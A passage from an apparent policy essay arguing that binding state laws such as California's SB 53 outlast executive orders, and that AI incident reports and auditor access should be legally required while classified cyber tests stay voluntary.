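Like a licence, any binding rule covers companies that would rather not take part and keeps careful ones from losing out to rivals. It is also harder to undo than a voluntary scheme. Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI less than 15 months after it was issued, and a later president could revoke Order 14409 just as easily. Repealing SB 53, however, would take a vote of California's legislature.

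The public seems to want more than promises from AI companies. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September, 73% of respondents worried that the companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm. The poll doesn't show which legal duties would work, though, and the state laws show that a duty can be binding and still require little. The fines are trivial for the largest developers, and the states have no testing centre that could judge the quality of a risk assessment. The federal government has that expertise but no authority to make a developer cooperate.

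Classified cyber tests can reasonably stay voluntary for now, since developers gain from government expertise and can fix the problems the tests find. But incident reports and access for auditors need to be required by law, because a company has the strongest reason to withhold them when something has gone badly wrong.
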